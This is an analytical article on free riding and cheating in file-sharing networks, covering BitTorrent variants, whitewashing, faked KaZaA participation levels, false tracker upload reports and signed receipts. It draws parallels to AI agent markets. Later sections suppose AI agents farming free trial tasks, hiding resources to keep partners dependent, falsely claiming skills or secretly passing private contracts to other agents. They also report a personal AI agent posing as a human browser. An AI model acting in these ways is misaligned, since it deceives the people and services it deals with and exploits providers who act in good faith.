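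Splitting one identity into several doesn't help either. If the first neighbour pretends to be three peers that each send 10 KB/s, each false peer gets 6.8 KB/s, and the total is still 20.3 KB/s. Levin and colleagues prove this for any number of false identities, provided the total sent stays the same.

Proportional share also makes it harder for neighbours to collude. In BitTorrent, a group could agree to send a peer almost nothing and still fill all its upload slots, unless enough outsiders were bidding for them. Under proportional share, a single outsider can stop this. If four colluders send 0.1 KB/s each and an outsider sends 5 KB/s, the outsider gets 93% of the peer's upload bandwidth.

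The paper's analysis supports a slightly weaker claim than its abstract, which calls the rule strategy-proof. Proportional share is not always a Nash equilibrium, because a peer following it repays every neighbour, while the best response may be to send nothing to those that offer a poor return. Levin and colleagues simulated a peer that knew all its neighbours' capacities and bids and could calculate its best response exactly. Its division of bandwidth differed from proportional share by about 30% on average, but its download was less than 1% faster.

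A more important limitation is that the model assumes uploading has no downside for users. Users choose their own upload limits, and the client then tries to download as fast as it can within them. In the example, the first neighbour has to upload 21 KB/s more, going from 9 to 30 KB/s, to download about 11 KB/s more. A user who wants the connection for something else might not make that trade. Proportional share ensures that users who withhold bandwidth download more slowly, but not that this will deter everyone. The proofs also don't cover other tricks, such as hiding pieces from neighbours.

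### How well PropShare worked

Levin and colleagues had to adapt the rule for PropShare. Under the rule, a peer that has received nothing sends nothing, so one peer has to send first. PropShare therefore sets aside 20% of its bandwidth for trying new neighbours. *LeechLock*, another proposed change to BitTorrent, points out that a free rider could download using only this share by moving from peer to peer. PropShare also averages what it received over the last four rounds, because otherwise two peers could get stuck sending only in alternate rounds.

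With each client capped at 100 KB/s, PropShare was faster than ordinary BitTorrent in 20 of 21 live swarms and about as fast as BitTyrant. Part of its lead over BitTorrent may come from having 500 connections, as the table above suggests.

The PlanetLab tests are more informative about the incentives. Levin and colleagues compared how fast a single peer downloaded with BitTyrant and with PropShare when all the other peers in the swarm ran the same client. Among BitTyrant peers, it finished in 70.5 seconds on average with PropShare and 86.9 with BitTyrant. Among PropShare peers, the times were 107 and 109 seconds, too close to tell apart. So a lone peer gained nothing by using BitTyrant in a PropShare swarm, which is what rewarding peers in proportion to their uploads was meant to ensure. However, a swarm of PropShare peers was slower overall than a swarm of BitTyrant peers.

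Sherman and colleagues found a more serious weakness in PropShare. They ran 50 leechers with upload speeds spread evenly between 1 and 50 KB/s and measured how many of the fastest ever received at least 90% of their upload speed back from other leechers. In a swarm of PropShare peers, only 16% did, compared with 59% for the original BitTorrent client and 78% for Azureus. PropShare has to measure how fast each neighbour is sending, but it trades with only a few at a time, and their speeds change before it can measure them all.

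The FairTorrent client chooses where to upload without measuring speeds. It keeps a running balance for each neighbour, bytes sent minus bytes received, and sends the next block of data to the neighbour with the lowest balance. If it has sent 10 blocks to X and received 12, and has sent 5 to Y and received 5, X's balance is two blocks below zero and Y's is zero, so X comes first. FairTorrent keeps uploading as long as any neighbour wants data, even when the balances are uneven, unlike the strict balancing schemes that Legout and colleagues criticised.

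In the same 50-leecher tests, all the fast FairTorrent peers reached the 90% mark within 15 seconds. While downloading a 32-megabyte file, no FairTorrent leecher gave the others more than 436 kilobytes beyond what it had received, compared with a maximum of 19 megabytes under PropShare. With 50 connections in the live swarms, the version of FairTorrent built on Azureus averaged 75 KB/s, well above the other three Azureus-based clients. FairTorrent's designers ran these tests themselves, but the improvement has a likely explanation. A peer can count bytes exactly, but it has to guess how fast a neighbour will send in the next round.

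### Which of these clients people used

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues report in *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client* that BitTyrant had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times by August 2007. Its last listed version came out a month later, and most people kept the client they already had. libtorrent still lists a BitTyrant-style way of choosing neighbours, but as a deprecated option, meaning developers should no longer use it.

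No major client seems to have adopted proportional share. libtorrent has no setting for it. Developers can choose between a fixed number of upload slots and a method that, according to the libtorrent manual, opens more slots when uploads are fast. That method decides how many neighbours to serve but doesn't give more bandwidth to those that upload more. Piatek and colleagues had doubted that redesigns to make BitTorrent fairer would catch on, because most users had slow connections and benefited from the unfairness.

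AI agents that trade web pages could use either proportional share or FairTorrent's running balances. Running balances would also suit agents that lend each other computing time, because those agents need a longer record.

Agents could also use BitTyrant's method of finding the least they can give a partner and still get what they want in return. Suppose an agent gives full access to its collection of web pages to any partner that supplies at least 1,000 pages a day. A partner that now sends 3,000 could send 10% less every few days until it loses access, then send slightly more. This requires only that the partner deal with the agent repeatedly and notice when it is refused access, so it wouldn't need to know the agent's rule.

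## Free service for newcomers and how it was exploited

A leecher that has just joined a swarm has nothing to trade, so it depends on the free data that other peers send through their random slots. Each peer sends only a little, but each leecher checks only its own records, so a peer that has taken free data from 200 others looks like a newcomer to the 201st.

Suppose every leecher has one random slot, sends 14 KB/s through it and has 50 neighbours competing for it. A free rider that uploads nothing and connects to 50 such leechers holds one slot at a time on average and needs about eight hours to download a 400-megabyte file. With 250 connections it averages five slots, downloads at 70 KB/s and finishes in just over an hour and a half.

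### Connecting to everyone and uploading nothing

Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, tested this idea on real swarms. They changed an existing client, CTorrent, so that it never uploaded any part of the file. Every 15 seconds, it contacted the tracker as if it had just joined and received another partial list of peers. It connected to every peer on those lists, which also helped it find more seeds. Seeds are especially valuable to a free rider because they upload without requiring anything in return.

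The researchers ran the modified client alongside an ordinary one, once in each of 15 public swarms. The free rider finished first in 12. The other three swarms had only about 50 to 75 peers, so the free rider could find few that the ordinary client hadn't already found. One of the 12 was almost as small, with about 83 peers, but 31 of them were seeds and the free rider could connect to them all.

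The comparison was uneven in the same way as the early BitTyrant tests, because the ordinary client had at most 50 connections. An honest client with hundreds of connections might have beaten both. The result therefore shows that a user could upload nothing and still download faster than with a standard client, but not that withholding uploads caused the improvement.

Sirivianos and colleagues then varied the number of free riders in swarms of about 300 leechers on PlanetLab. Every leecher could upload and download at up to 30 KB/s, and the file was 12 megabytes. These are the average download times:

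| Share of free riders | Free riders (seconds) | Compliant peers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

Free riders had an advantage when they were rare, but they lost it once they made up around 40% of peers. At 60%, only four peers uploaded for every ten that downloaded, and many more free riders competed for each random slot. Compliant peers could still win ranked slots by uploading to one another, and they gradually formed trading groups that free riders could not join.

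But even at 60%, a free rider waited only 9% longer than a compliant peer and uploaded nothing. A user with a slow or metered upload connection might accept that delay. The experiment also favored free riders in one respect, because compliant peers stayed on as seeds after finishing their downloads, which many real users don't do.

At about the same time, students and researchers at ETH Zurich built BitThief, a client that used much the same method. Locher, Moore and colleagues (2006) report in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* that it could download entire files without contributing any real data, even in swarms with no seeds, where everything it received came from other leechers. ETH Zurich published the January 2007 version of the source code on its *BitThief* page, so anyone could try it.

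### A limit on what each neighbour can owe

Jun and Ahamad (2005), in *Incentives in BitTorrent Induce Free Riding*, had already shown that a peer could upload very little and still download about as fast as others, even without hundreds of connections. They had 150 leechers on PlanetLab download a 33-megabyte file, with no more than 40 neighbours each. Half could upload at up to 100 KB/s, while the other half, the near-free riders, were limited to 4 KB/s. The near-free riders finished in 1,072 seconds on average after uploading 3 megabytes each, while the normal peers took 1,075 seconds and uploaded 64 megabytes each.

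The seed can't have been the free riders' main source of data. It divided 100 KB/s equally among all 150 leechers, which comes to about 0.7 megabytes each over the whole download. But it may have been too slow for peers to benefit from uploading, as in Legout and colleagues' test with a 100 KB/s seed, so uploading may matter more in a well-supplied swarm than Jun and Ahamad's result suggests.

They proposed replacing BitTorrent's slots with a limit on how far any neighbour can fall behind:

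```
u − d ≤ f × c
```

Here *u* is the amount a peer has sent to a neighbour, *d* is the amount it has received back, *c* is the size of one piece and *f* is a "nice factor" of at least 1. In the experiments, *c* was 128 kilobytes and *f* was 1, so a peer gave a stranger one piece, then waited until it got something back.

Under this rule, near-free riders took 6,068 seconds on average, compared with 1,516 for peers that followed the rule. They also uploaded 23 megabytes each, only because they had to stay so long.

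But the deficit limit also slowed honest peers. Jun and Ahamad ran swarms in which all peers followed the same rule and had upload limits between 1 and 100 KB/s. The average download took 1,123 seconds with ordinary BitTorrent and 1,672 seconds with the deficit limit, which is 49% longer. A peer waiting for others to reciprocate leaves unused some capacity that an ordinary BitTorrent peer would give to someone else.

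The results from swarms with free riders count even more against the proposal. Honest peers finished in 1,075 seconds when they tolerated the free riders and in 1,516 seconds when they shut them out. They uploaded less under the stricter rule, 37 megabytes instead of 64, but a user who cared only about speed would have preferred to tolerate the free riders.

Jun and Ahamad argue that the generous system can't last, because users will learn to free ride until there is too little left to share. That would hurt compliant peers, which took more than twice as long to download in PlanetLab swarms with 60% free riders as in a swarm with none. But the argument depends on large numbers of users switching to free riding, which neither experiment tested.

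A free rider with enough neighbours could also get around the limit. With 40 neighbours, the free pieces add up to about 5 megabytes, or 15% of the 33-megabyte file. With 250 neighbours, they add up to 32 megabytes, nearly the whole file. Getting all of a 400-megabyte file this way would take more than 3,000 neighbours. Jun and Ahamad excluded this possibility by assuming that peers wouldn't seek extra neighbours or use several identities.

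### Returning as a stranger

Whitewashing would defeat the deficit limit, because a free rider that owed one piece to each neighbour could change its name and owe nothing.

Sirivianos and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which their free rider disconnected and reconnected after a leecher had given it some data and then choked it. CTorrent doesn't offer its random slot to a peer that had it recently, but it deletes its record of a peer that disconnects, so the free rider could rejoin the queue as a new peer.

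Whitewashing slightly slowed the free riders. In swarms with 10% free riders, they took 852 seconds on average with whitewashing and 823 without it. Compliant peers also slowed down, from 872 to 903 seconds. The researchers attribute both slowdowns to whitewashers taking up random slots that compliant peers would otherwise have used to find each other. With less trading, pieces spread more slowly through the swarm, and the free riders had less to take.

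That is plausible for 30 free riders in a swarm of 300. But the researchers saw the same pattern with only three free riders (1%), whose average time rose from 644 to 680 seconds. Three peers could hardly disrupt the swarm, so the time lost in reconnecting, or chance, seems a likelier cause.

Peers also had little to gain from whitewashing in BitTorrent, because a leecher ranks its neighbours on only the last 20 seconds or so, and a bad record soon fades. Whitewashing is much more useful when records last. Keeping longer records could help a network catch free riders, but it also gives them more reason to change names.

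### Why free names make newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what a community loses when anyone can start again under a new name. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name.

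Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and new ones replace them, so the average stay is ten rounds. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and cheating leaves a player no better off. But if players can change names freely and everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat every round under a new name and collect 2 per round instead of 1, though if everyone does this, they all get 0.

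The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player doesn't, so the newcomer gets −1 and the established player gets 2. Now consider an established player who is tempted to cheat:

- Cheating brings 1 extra point this round.
- Next round, a player who kept a good name can expect 1.1 points on average, since nine opponents in ten are established and pay 1, and the tenth is a newcomer who pays 2.
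- A player who changed names can expect −0.8, since nine opponents in ten charge dues and the tenth is another newcomer.
- The difference is 1.9 points. There is a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 1.71.

The loss is greater than the gain, so players keep their names. Established players don't have to charge dues every time, because charging them in about 58% of these meetings is enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

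The drawback is that some meetings produce a total of 1 point instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick show that the average loss per player per round is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. At 10% turnover the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and at 20% it loses 11%.

In a large population, the kinder rule of distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would still leave them under suspicion nearly all the time, because somebody makes a mistake or causes trouble in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than charging dues, at least when turnover is below 30%. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion with evolutionary models, in which players who judge others by reputation can defeat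 whitewashers only if they seldom help strangers. This reluctance to help makes the whole community worse off.

Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and online trades of cards for the game Magic, in which the trader without a reputation has to send cards first.

A cash fee for each new name avoids the wasted meetings, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. If some players care only a hundredth as much about money as the rest, a fee that stops them from cheating for 1 point would have to be worth more than 100 points to an ordinary player. Ordinary players would never join, because their entire stay is worth only 10 points.

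Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one name for a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the name without seeing it, so the name stays anonymous but its owner can't replace it. Players can then trust newcomers who have such a name and distrust everyone else. This requires somebody to check that each applicant is a different person, and file-sharing networks never had anyone to do that.

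### Gentler policies towards strangers

Feldman and colleagues wanted peers to be generous when most strangers were honest and strict when most were whitewashers. In their policy, each peer tracks how much service strangers have recently provided (*p*) and used (*c*), and helps the next stranger with probability *p*/*c*. If strangers have provided 4 services and used 6, the next one has a 67% chance of getting help. If they have provided 1 and used 9, the chance falls to 11%.

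The researchers compared this adaptive policy with two fixed ones in simulations where free riders changed names after every transaction. Always helping strangers failed completely, while always refusing them worked if peers shared their records and some players cooperated unconditionally. When each peer had only its own records, refusing strangers meant that cooperation never started, because no peer would help first. The adaptive policy worked in both cases, and with shared records it did as well as always refusing strangers until about 10% of the population was leaving each round.

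An honest newcomer who arrives during a wave of whitewashing is still refused service because of what others did. The adaptive policy lowers the dues imposed on newcomers when whitewashing is less of a threat, but it doesn't remove them.

Levin and colleagues proposed making newcomers useful from the start. Suppose peers A and B are already trading and a newcomer, N, asks A for data:

1. A encrypts a block of the file and sends it to N. It also sends B a hash of the encrypted block.
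2. N forwards the encrypted block to B. Meanwhile, B sends A an encrypted block of its own.
3. B checks N's block against the hash and tells A that it arrived intact.
4. A gives N and B the key to its block, and B gives A the key to the other one.

N started with nothing but has now uploaded as much as it downloaded, and A has received a block in return for the one it gave. If N is really B under another name, B has still given A a block in return. N has to trust A to release the key, but Levin and colleagues suggest that A could use a weak key, which N could crack if A withheld it. Cracking the key would take N longer than A would have taken to send it.

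Sirivianos and colleagues suggested limiting how many peers a newcomer can contact. The tracker would give everyone the same complete list of peers in the swarm, and a shared formula would determine which of them each client could contact in a given period. A peer could run the formula itself and reject any client that wasn't entitled to connect. The researchers hadn't tested this, and it would greatly increase the tracker's workload.

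*T Chain*, a later proposal for cooperative computing, notes that no existing technique had been notably successful at preventing free riding, and that free riders often exploit the bandwidth peers donate to newcomers.

### Free credits, trial tasks and fresh reputations

Companies that sell AI services face a similar problem when they give new customers free credits. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) examines a program that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk. Each account comes with a small allowance of Anthropic's Claude, and the program combines the allowances into one high-volume service. Such accounts are for sale on Telegram, where one seller offered access to Claude for six cents on the dollar.

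*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes users creating accounts in bulk to collect free credits from a service that gave access to several companies' models. The founder of ChatPRD, an AI tool for product managers, lost tens of thousands of dollars in a year to several kinds of fraud, including the farming of free trials. *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (Vo, 2026) reports that the company eventually stopped offering free trials. Honest new customers now have to pay from the start because earlier users abused the trials, much as Friedman and Resnick's model would predict.

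In these cases, people used automated tools against companies. There is little evidence on whether autonomous agents do this to one another, and nobody seems to have measured how often they farm trial tasks or starting reputations. The file-sharing results do suggest where to look for such abuse.

Using one company's free tier more than once takes multiple accounts, but in an open agent market with many providers, one identity may be enough. Suppose the importer's agent has a 50-page contract to translate, and new translation agents offer a free one-page trial to attract business. The importer's agent could send a different page to each of 50 agents and never pay anyone. A public registry already lists the agents, so it wouldn't even need to ask a tracker for more names every 15 seconds.

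The translators could protect themselves by choosing the trial text, so that the sample shows their skill but is useless to the buyer. BitTorrent peers couldn't do this, since any missing piece is useful to a leecher. However, choosing the text would also let a dishonest translator prepare a perfect sample in advance.

Giving new agents a starting reputation encourages whitewashing. If a registry gives every new agent three stars out of five, an agent whose rating falls to two can register again and return to three. Starting everyone at the bottom removes that temptation, but then good new agents have to work cheaply until they have a record. A registration fee would have the weakness Friedman and Resnick identified, because a fee high enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could keep out the owner of an agent that earns five cents a job.

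Agents that trade web pages could use Jun and Ahamad's limit and give each stranger, say, 100 pages before expecting any back. A free rider that approached 1,000 such agents could still collect 100,000 pages. Levin and colleagues' method would suit these agents better, because a newcomer with no pages could earn its first batch by delivering an encrypted copy of it to another agent.

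## Self-reported contribution and status

BitTorrent peers don't know how a newcomer has treated others. A network could ask each peer what it has done elsewhere, but the reply would be a self-report, a statement about a participant's own contribution, ability or status that the recipient can't check. KaZaA, a file-sharing network of the early 2000s, gave better service to peers that reported a good record, and some users ran programs that faked one.

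### KaZaA's participation level

KaZaA had more than 3 million active users on a typical day when Liang, Kumar and Ross, in *Understanding KaZaA*, measured its traffic in 2003. Its client gave each user a participation level, for which Cai (2004), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Incentives in P2P Systems*, gives this formula:

```
participation level = (megabytes uploaded / megabytes downloaded) × 100
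```

A user who had uploaded 300 megabytes and downloaded 200 had a level of 150, while one who had uploaded 50 and downloaded 500 had a level of 10. The formula may be incomplete, because Anagnostakis and Greenwald, in *Exchange-based Incentive Mechanisms for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing*, describe a calculation that also counted time spent online.

When several users were waiting for files from the same peer, that peer's client gave priority to those with the highest levels. But each client calculated and announced its own user's level, and the peer receiving the announcement couldn't check it.

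In December 2002, HITBSecNews' *NEW Kazaa 2.0.2 Participation level hack!* advertised a program that altered the KaZaA client in memory while it was running. Users could freeze their participation level so that downloading no longer lowered it. Another hack raised the level to 1,000 if the user ran it a few times.

Suppose five people with levels of 60, 90, 150, 1,000 and 1,000 are waiting for one upload slot, and both of the 1,000s are false. The user with 150 has uploaded the most relative to what they downloaded, but has to wait behind two people who may have uploaded nothing. Uploading more is unlikely to help, because an honest user needs to upload ten times as much as they download to reach 1,000. Since each upload is another user's download, users who manage this can account for at most a tenth of all downloads.

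Nobody seems to have counted how many users faked their levels. Anagnostakis and Greenwald call the modifications "widely used" but give no percentage. Liang and colleagues write that many users ran KaZaA Lite, an unofficial copy of the client, but that doesn't mean they all faked their levels. According to TechSpot's *Kazaa lite is no more*, the project was meant to block adverts and spyware, and its conflict with KaZaA's owner was over copyright. The 2002 hack also worked on KaZaA Lite, which suggests that the copy didn't yet freeze levels automatically. Still, faking a level was so easy that an uploader had little reason to trust a high one.

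### Records that nobody gains by falsifying

eMule, another file-sharing program of the period, also rewarded past uploads, but each client relied on its own records. If peer Y sends 500 megabytes to peer X, X's client notes this and moves Y up the queue the next time Y asks for something. X's user could edit the record, but then X would simply favour the wrong people. Anagnostakis, Harmantzis and colleagues (2006), in *On the Impact of Practical P2P Incentive Mechanisms on User Behavior*, call the method cheat-proof in this limited sense.

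However, Y can spend its credit only at X, so the credit is worthless if X leaves the network or never has a file that Y wants. Some versions of the eMule client also ignored credit, and nothing in the system penalised them.

Anagnostakis and Greenwald proposed a design without long-term records, in which a peer gives priority to anyone who can supply something it wants at the same time. Exchanges can also run in a ring, with each peer serving the next, which helps peers that can't both serve each other directly. Each request lists the peers waiting for files from the requester, and a client can use these lists to find rings of up to five peers.

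In a simulation of 200 peers, half shared nothing. When each peer could upload at 40 kilobits per second, direct swaps alone let sharing peers finish their downloads in less than half the time free riders needed. When longer rings were also allowed, sharing peers were about four times as fast as free riders. A peer in this system gains nothing by exaggerating its past uploads, but it can still lie about which files it has.

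### False upload totals on private trackers

A private tracker admits only registered members and records each member's share ratio, which is the amount uploaded divided by the amount downloaded. Members whose ratio falls too low can lose access. Some trackers required users to upload at least half as much as they downloaded.

The tracker takes no part in the transfers, so it relies on the clients for these numbers. Brooks and Aslanian (2009), in *BitTorrent Protocol Abuses*, explain that every client contacts the tracker from time to time and reports how much it has uploaded, how much it has downloaded and how much it still needs. The message is an ordinary web request with a code that identifies the user. For someone who has finished a 400-megabyte file and uploaded 50 megabytes, the relevant part looks like this, in bytes:

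```
uploaded=52428800&downloaded=419430400&left=0
```

The user can claim a ratio of 1 just by sending 419430400 as the first number too. RatioMaster is a program made to send such messages without uploading the data.

StealthBomber, a modified version of Cohen's client, by contrast downloads the file but reports that it has transferred nothing, and it never announces that the download is complete. The tracker receives the same messages it would get from an honest client that can't connect to anyone, which makes this form of cheating harder to detect.

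Many private trackers ban clients they associate with cheating or accept only clients on an approved list. This stops people who openly use an unapproved client. However, the client's name and version are also self-reported, so a cheating program can send the name of an approved client.

Operators can also look for implausible reports. Brooks and Aslanian suggest watching for sudden jumps in a user's reported upload total and for uploads reported in a swarm with no leechers, where nobody could have received the data. A careful cheat can evade both checks by choosing busy swarms and raising the total slowly.

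Amanshauser (2009), in *On the detection of cheating on private BitTorrent trackers*, developed two methods that compare reports from different peers. One checks whether the totals within a swarm are consistent. In the simplest form of such a check, uploads and downloads should add up to the same amount. Take a swarm with one seed, A, and three leechers:

| Peer | True upload (MB) | Reported upload (MB) | Reported download (MB) |
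|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| D | 50 | 350 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 600 |

The peers report 300 megabytes more uploading than downloading, so someone must have sent a false number, but the totals don't show who. D may have inflated its uploads, or D may be honest and a StealthBomber user may have downloaded 300 megabytes from it without reporting it. In a real swarm, the totals also differ slightly because clients report at different times.

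Amanshauser's other method combines what peers do in several swarms. If D has been in 12 swarms that all show too much uploading, and no other peer was in more than two of them, D is the obvious suspect. The thesis reports that both methods worked, even against cheats who tried to avoid detection.

Two users who coordinate their lies can get past a comparison of totals. If D claims to have sent 300 megabytes to E, and E reports receiving them, the totals match. E's ratio falls, but E may be a friend with a high ratio or an account that D also controls.

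### Claiming pieces and hiding them

A BitTorrent peer also self-reports which pieces it has. Its neighbours use these reports to decide whether it has anything they want, and a peer that has nothing they want can't win ranked slots.

Anagnostakis and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a peer could keep more connections open by claiming pieces it doesn't have. Levin and colleagues argue that such lies are easy to detect, because a neighbour will soon ask for the piece. If it doesn't arrive, the neighbour can give the liar less bandwidth. Sending junk data instead doesn't help for long, because it fails the hash check.

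A peer that falsely claims to have a file is harder to catch if it can get the file from someone else. Anagnostakis and Greenwald describe how a middleman could do this in their exchange system. Alice has file X and wants Y, while Bob has Y and wants X. The middleman tells Alice that he has Y and tells Bob that he has X. He then passes Bob's blocks to Alice and Alice's to Bob, keeping a copy of whatever he wants. Checking the blocks doesn't expose him because both receive genuine data, although they could have traded directly.

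Their remedy is for Alice and Bob to encrypt their blocks and label each with its sender's name, which the middleman can't alter. A trusted peer checks a sample, then exchanges the keys directly between the senders named on the labels, so the middleman can't read the blocks. He could still get around this by first obtaining a genuine block of each file and trading those. Anagnostakis and Greenwald had no complete solution, but thought this would be too much trouble for most cheats.

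Hiding pieces is more promising, because a neighbour can't request a piece that hasn't been announced to it. Suppose peer P has pieces 1 and 2, and its neighbours J and K have neither. If P announces both, J may take piece 1 and K piece 2. J and K can then trade with each other and no longer need P. If P announces only piece 1, J and K both take it, have nothing to trade with each other, and must return to P for piece 2.

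Levin and colleagues turned this into a strategy. The client reveals a new piece to a neighbour only when that neighbour has lost interest in the client. It chooses a piece that the neighbour lacks but that as many of the client's other neighbours as possible have or know the client has. The piece therefore gives the neighbour little to trade with them.

They tested this on PlanetLab with a peer that joined 20 seconds after everyone else, which made it hard to have anything others wanted. In the run they present, the peer kept more of its neighbours interested for longer than an ordinary client did, and it finished sooner. One run doesn't establish how much a typical user would gain. When every peer hid pieces, downloads took 12% longer on average, because peers had to guess which pieces would interest neighbours that were also hiding some of theirs.

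Hiding a piece from everyone works less well. In another experiment on 25 machines, a group of colluding peers refused to announce the same piece. This made the piece look rare, so ordinary clients, which request the rarest pieces first, downloaded it earlier. The colluders sometimes finished faster than the other peers, but slowed the whole swarm when there were many colluders.

One way to prevent peers from hiding pieces is to stop relying on their own lists. In *RatFish*, Backes, Ciobotaru and Krohmer design a protocol in which the tracker records which pieces each peer has and helps coordinate the exchanges. They prove that no single peer can do better by breaking the rules, but the proof doesn't cover groups of peers or one user with several identities. The protocol also gives the tracker more work.

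### Receipts signed by the receiver

A tracker can avoid relying on an uploader's word by asking the downloader. Wicht, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers*, built a system in which uploaders earn credit only for transfers that the other side has confirmed. Each user has a private key that creates digital signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. When A sends a piece to B, the following happens:

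1. B checks the piece against its hash.
2. B signs a receipt that names the file, the piece, A's public key and the current time period, such as the hour.
3. A checks the signature. If B refuses to sign, A stops serving B.
4. A collects receipts from everyone it has served and sends them to the tracker.
5. The tracker rejects the whole report if any receipt in it is out of date or has been used before. Otherwise, it adds the transfers to A's upload total and to the download totals of the peers that signed.

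RatioMaster would fail here because it can't forge other people's signatures. StealthBomber would fail too, since the uploader's receipts reveal the download even if the downloader reports nothing. To stop a dishonest operator from changing the numbers, the tracker runs inside a protected area of the processor and stores the totals on a blockchain.

Step 3 leaves a small gap because A has to send the piece before B signs. If B disappears without signing, A loses credit for only one piece, but B can do the same to other senders. If pieces are 2 megabytes each, a peer that takes one unsigned piece from each of 200 senders gets 400 megabytes with no downloads on its record.

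The receipts also take time to create. Wicht and colleagues measured 134 milliseconds for each signature on a small cloud machine and simulated the effect on a 1-gigabyte download at 1 megabyte per second:

| Piece size | Number of receipts | Download time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No receipts | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 MB | 512 | 1,063 |
| 256 KB | 4,096 | 1,524 |

The download takes only 6% longer with large pieces, but 52% longer with 256-kilobyte pieces. At 20 megabytes per second, the small pieces reduce the download speed by over 90%.

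These figures are close to the time needed for signing alone. Checking a receipt took another 341 milliseconds. A peer that uploads four small pieces a second would need about 1.4 seconds of computing to check each second's receipts, so it would fall increasingly behind.

The tracker also has to check the receipts. Combining signatures in batches of 100 makes this about twice as fast, at about 0.14 seconds per receipt. But if 1,000 people download a 400-megabyte file in 1,600 pieces, they produce 1.6 million receipts, which would take the test machine about 63 hours to check. With 2-megabyte pieces, it would take about 8 hours.

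The prototype was written in Python, so better software could probably reduce these times a great deal. Wicht and colleagues also suggest signing once for every ten pieces, or using a faster type of signature that they estimate would take 0.2 milliseconds per piece. They didn't test either option in full downloads. Signing less often means a sender loses more credit when a receiver leaves without signing.

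Receipts can't stop two users from signing for transfers that never took place. The tracker checks the signature and the piece's listed hash, but it never receives the piece. Anyone with the torrent file has the hashes, so B can sign for all 1,600 pieces without receiving any. Since each receipt names a time period, B could sign for the same pieces again an hour later.

Wicht and colleagues reply that collusion brings no net gain, because every megabyte added to A's uploads is also added to B's downloads. That is true only if B's owner cares about B's record. A user about to leave the site no longer needs a good ratio and could sign false receipts for a friend. New accounts also start with some free upload credit, so a user who can open extra accounts can transfer that credit to a main one. In the published algorithm, the tracker checks B's reputation when B starts a download, but not when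 A submits B's receipts, so a throwaway account could keep signing after its own ratio had collapsed.

The system therefore depends on extra accounts being hard to get. Wicht and colleagues assume that the site interviews applicants or holds members responsible for the people they invite. They leave a formal analysis of collusion to future work.

### What agents claim about themselves

Under A2A, the protocol that the importer's agent used to send its contract to a stranger, agents describe themselves in Agent Cards. An Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's name, network address and skills, and the agent's owner writes it. The owner can sign the card, which lets others check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. But nothing in the signature shows that the agent can do what the card claims. (Many entries in agent registries don't declare any service at all.)

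A client that ranks agents by the skills listed on their cards is in much the same position as a KaZaA peer that ranked users by their announced levels. A BitTorrent peer that falsely claims to have a piece is caught at the next request for it, but an agent that falsely claims to read Portuguese may go undetected through many requests if its clients can't read Portuguese either.

An agent can also claim a skill and secretly pass the work to another agent that has it, like the middleman in the file exchange. This may suit the client, who gets a good summary without having to find the specialist. But the contract has now gone to an agent the importer never chose, and a middleman who keeps a copy of a private contract does more harm than one who keeps a copy of a film.

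Agents that trade web pages have the same reason as BitTorrent peers to hide what they have. An agent could offer each partner only the pages that the agent's other partners already hold, so that the partners have little to trade among themselves and keep trading with the agent.

### Bots posing as agents and agents posing as people

Some programs misreport what they are. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from programs that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All the visits went to the sign-in page and produced errors, because attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The false visits were about one and a half times as numerous as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted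 across five industries that week.

A personal AI agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser on a telecom company's websites, where it signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. Its visits began the day after a large consumer platform launched it in September, and within three weeks they grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000.

A browser update exposed the automated visits. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while adoption among the automated visitors rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, probably because one operator had updated all its browsers together. The company monitored the visits but let them continue because they seemed harmless.

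These two cases show that such impersonation happens on a large scale, but not how common it is across the web. Attackers may pose as a well-known agent because they hope sites will let it in, while an agent's operator may hide that it is automated because they expect sites to block it otherwise.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do, much as tracker operators look for reported uploads that nobody could have received. A visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails is suspicious whatever name it gives. Sites can limit extra checks to payments and account changes, since 85% of the agent visits in a separate sample only read pages or compared products.

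Signatures would solve part of this problem. If the operator of a well-known agent signed its requests, a site could reject impostors using the agent's name. But an agent posing as a person would leave the signature out.

### Claims about hardware

Networks where owners rent out spare computing power have a similar problem. Suppose a network pays more for machines with an expensive graphics chip, and a program on each machine reports which chip the machine has. The owner controls the machine, so they can change the report, just as KaZaA users changed their levels.

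Some processors can produce evidence that is much harder to fake than a chip's name typed into a file. Wicht and colleagues used Intel's TDX, which can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, showing that particular code is running in a genuine protected area. Creating the statement took 17 milliseconds and checking it took about a second, which is a short delay if the network does this only once per machine.

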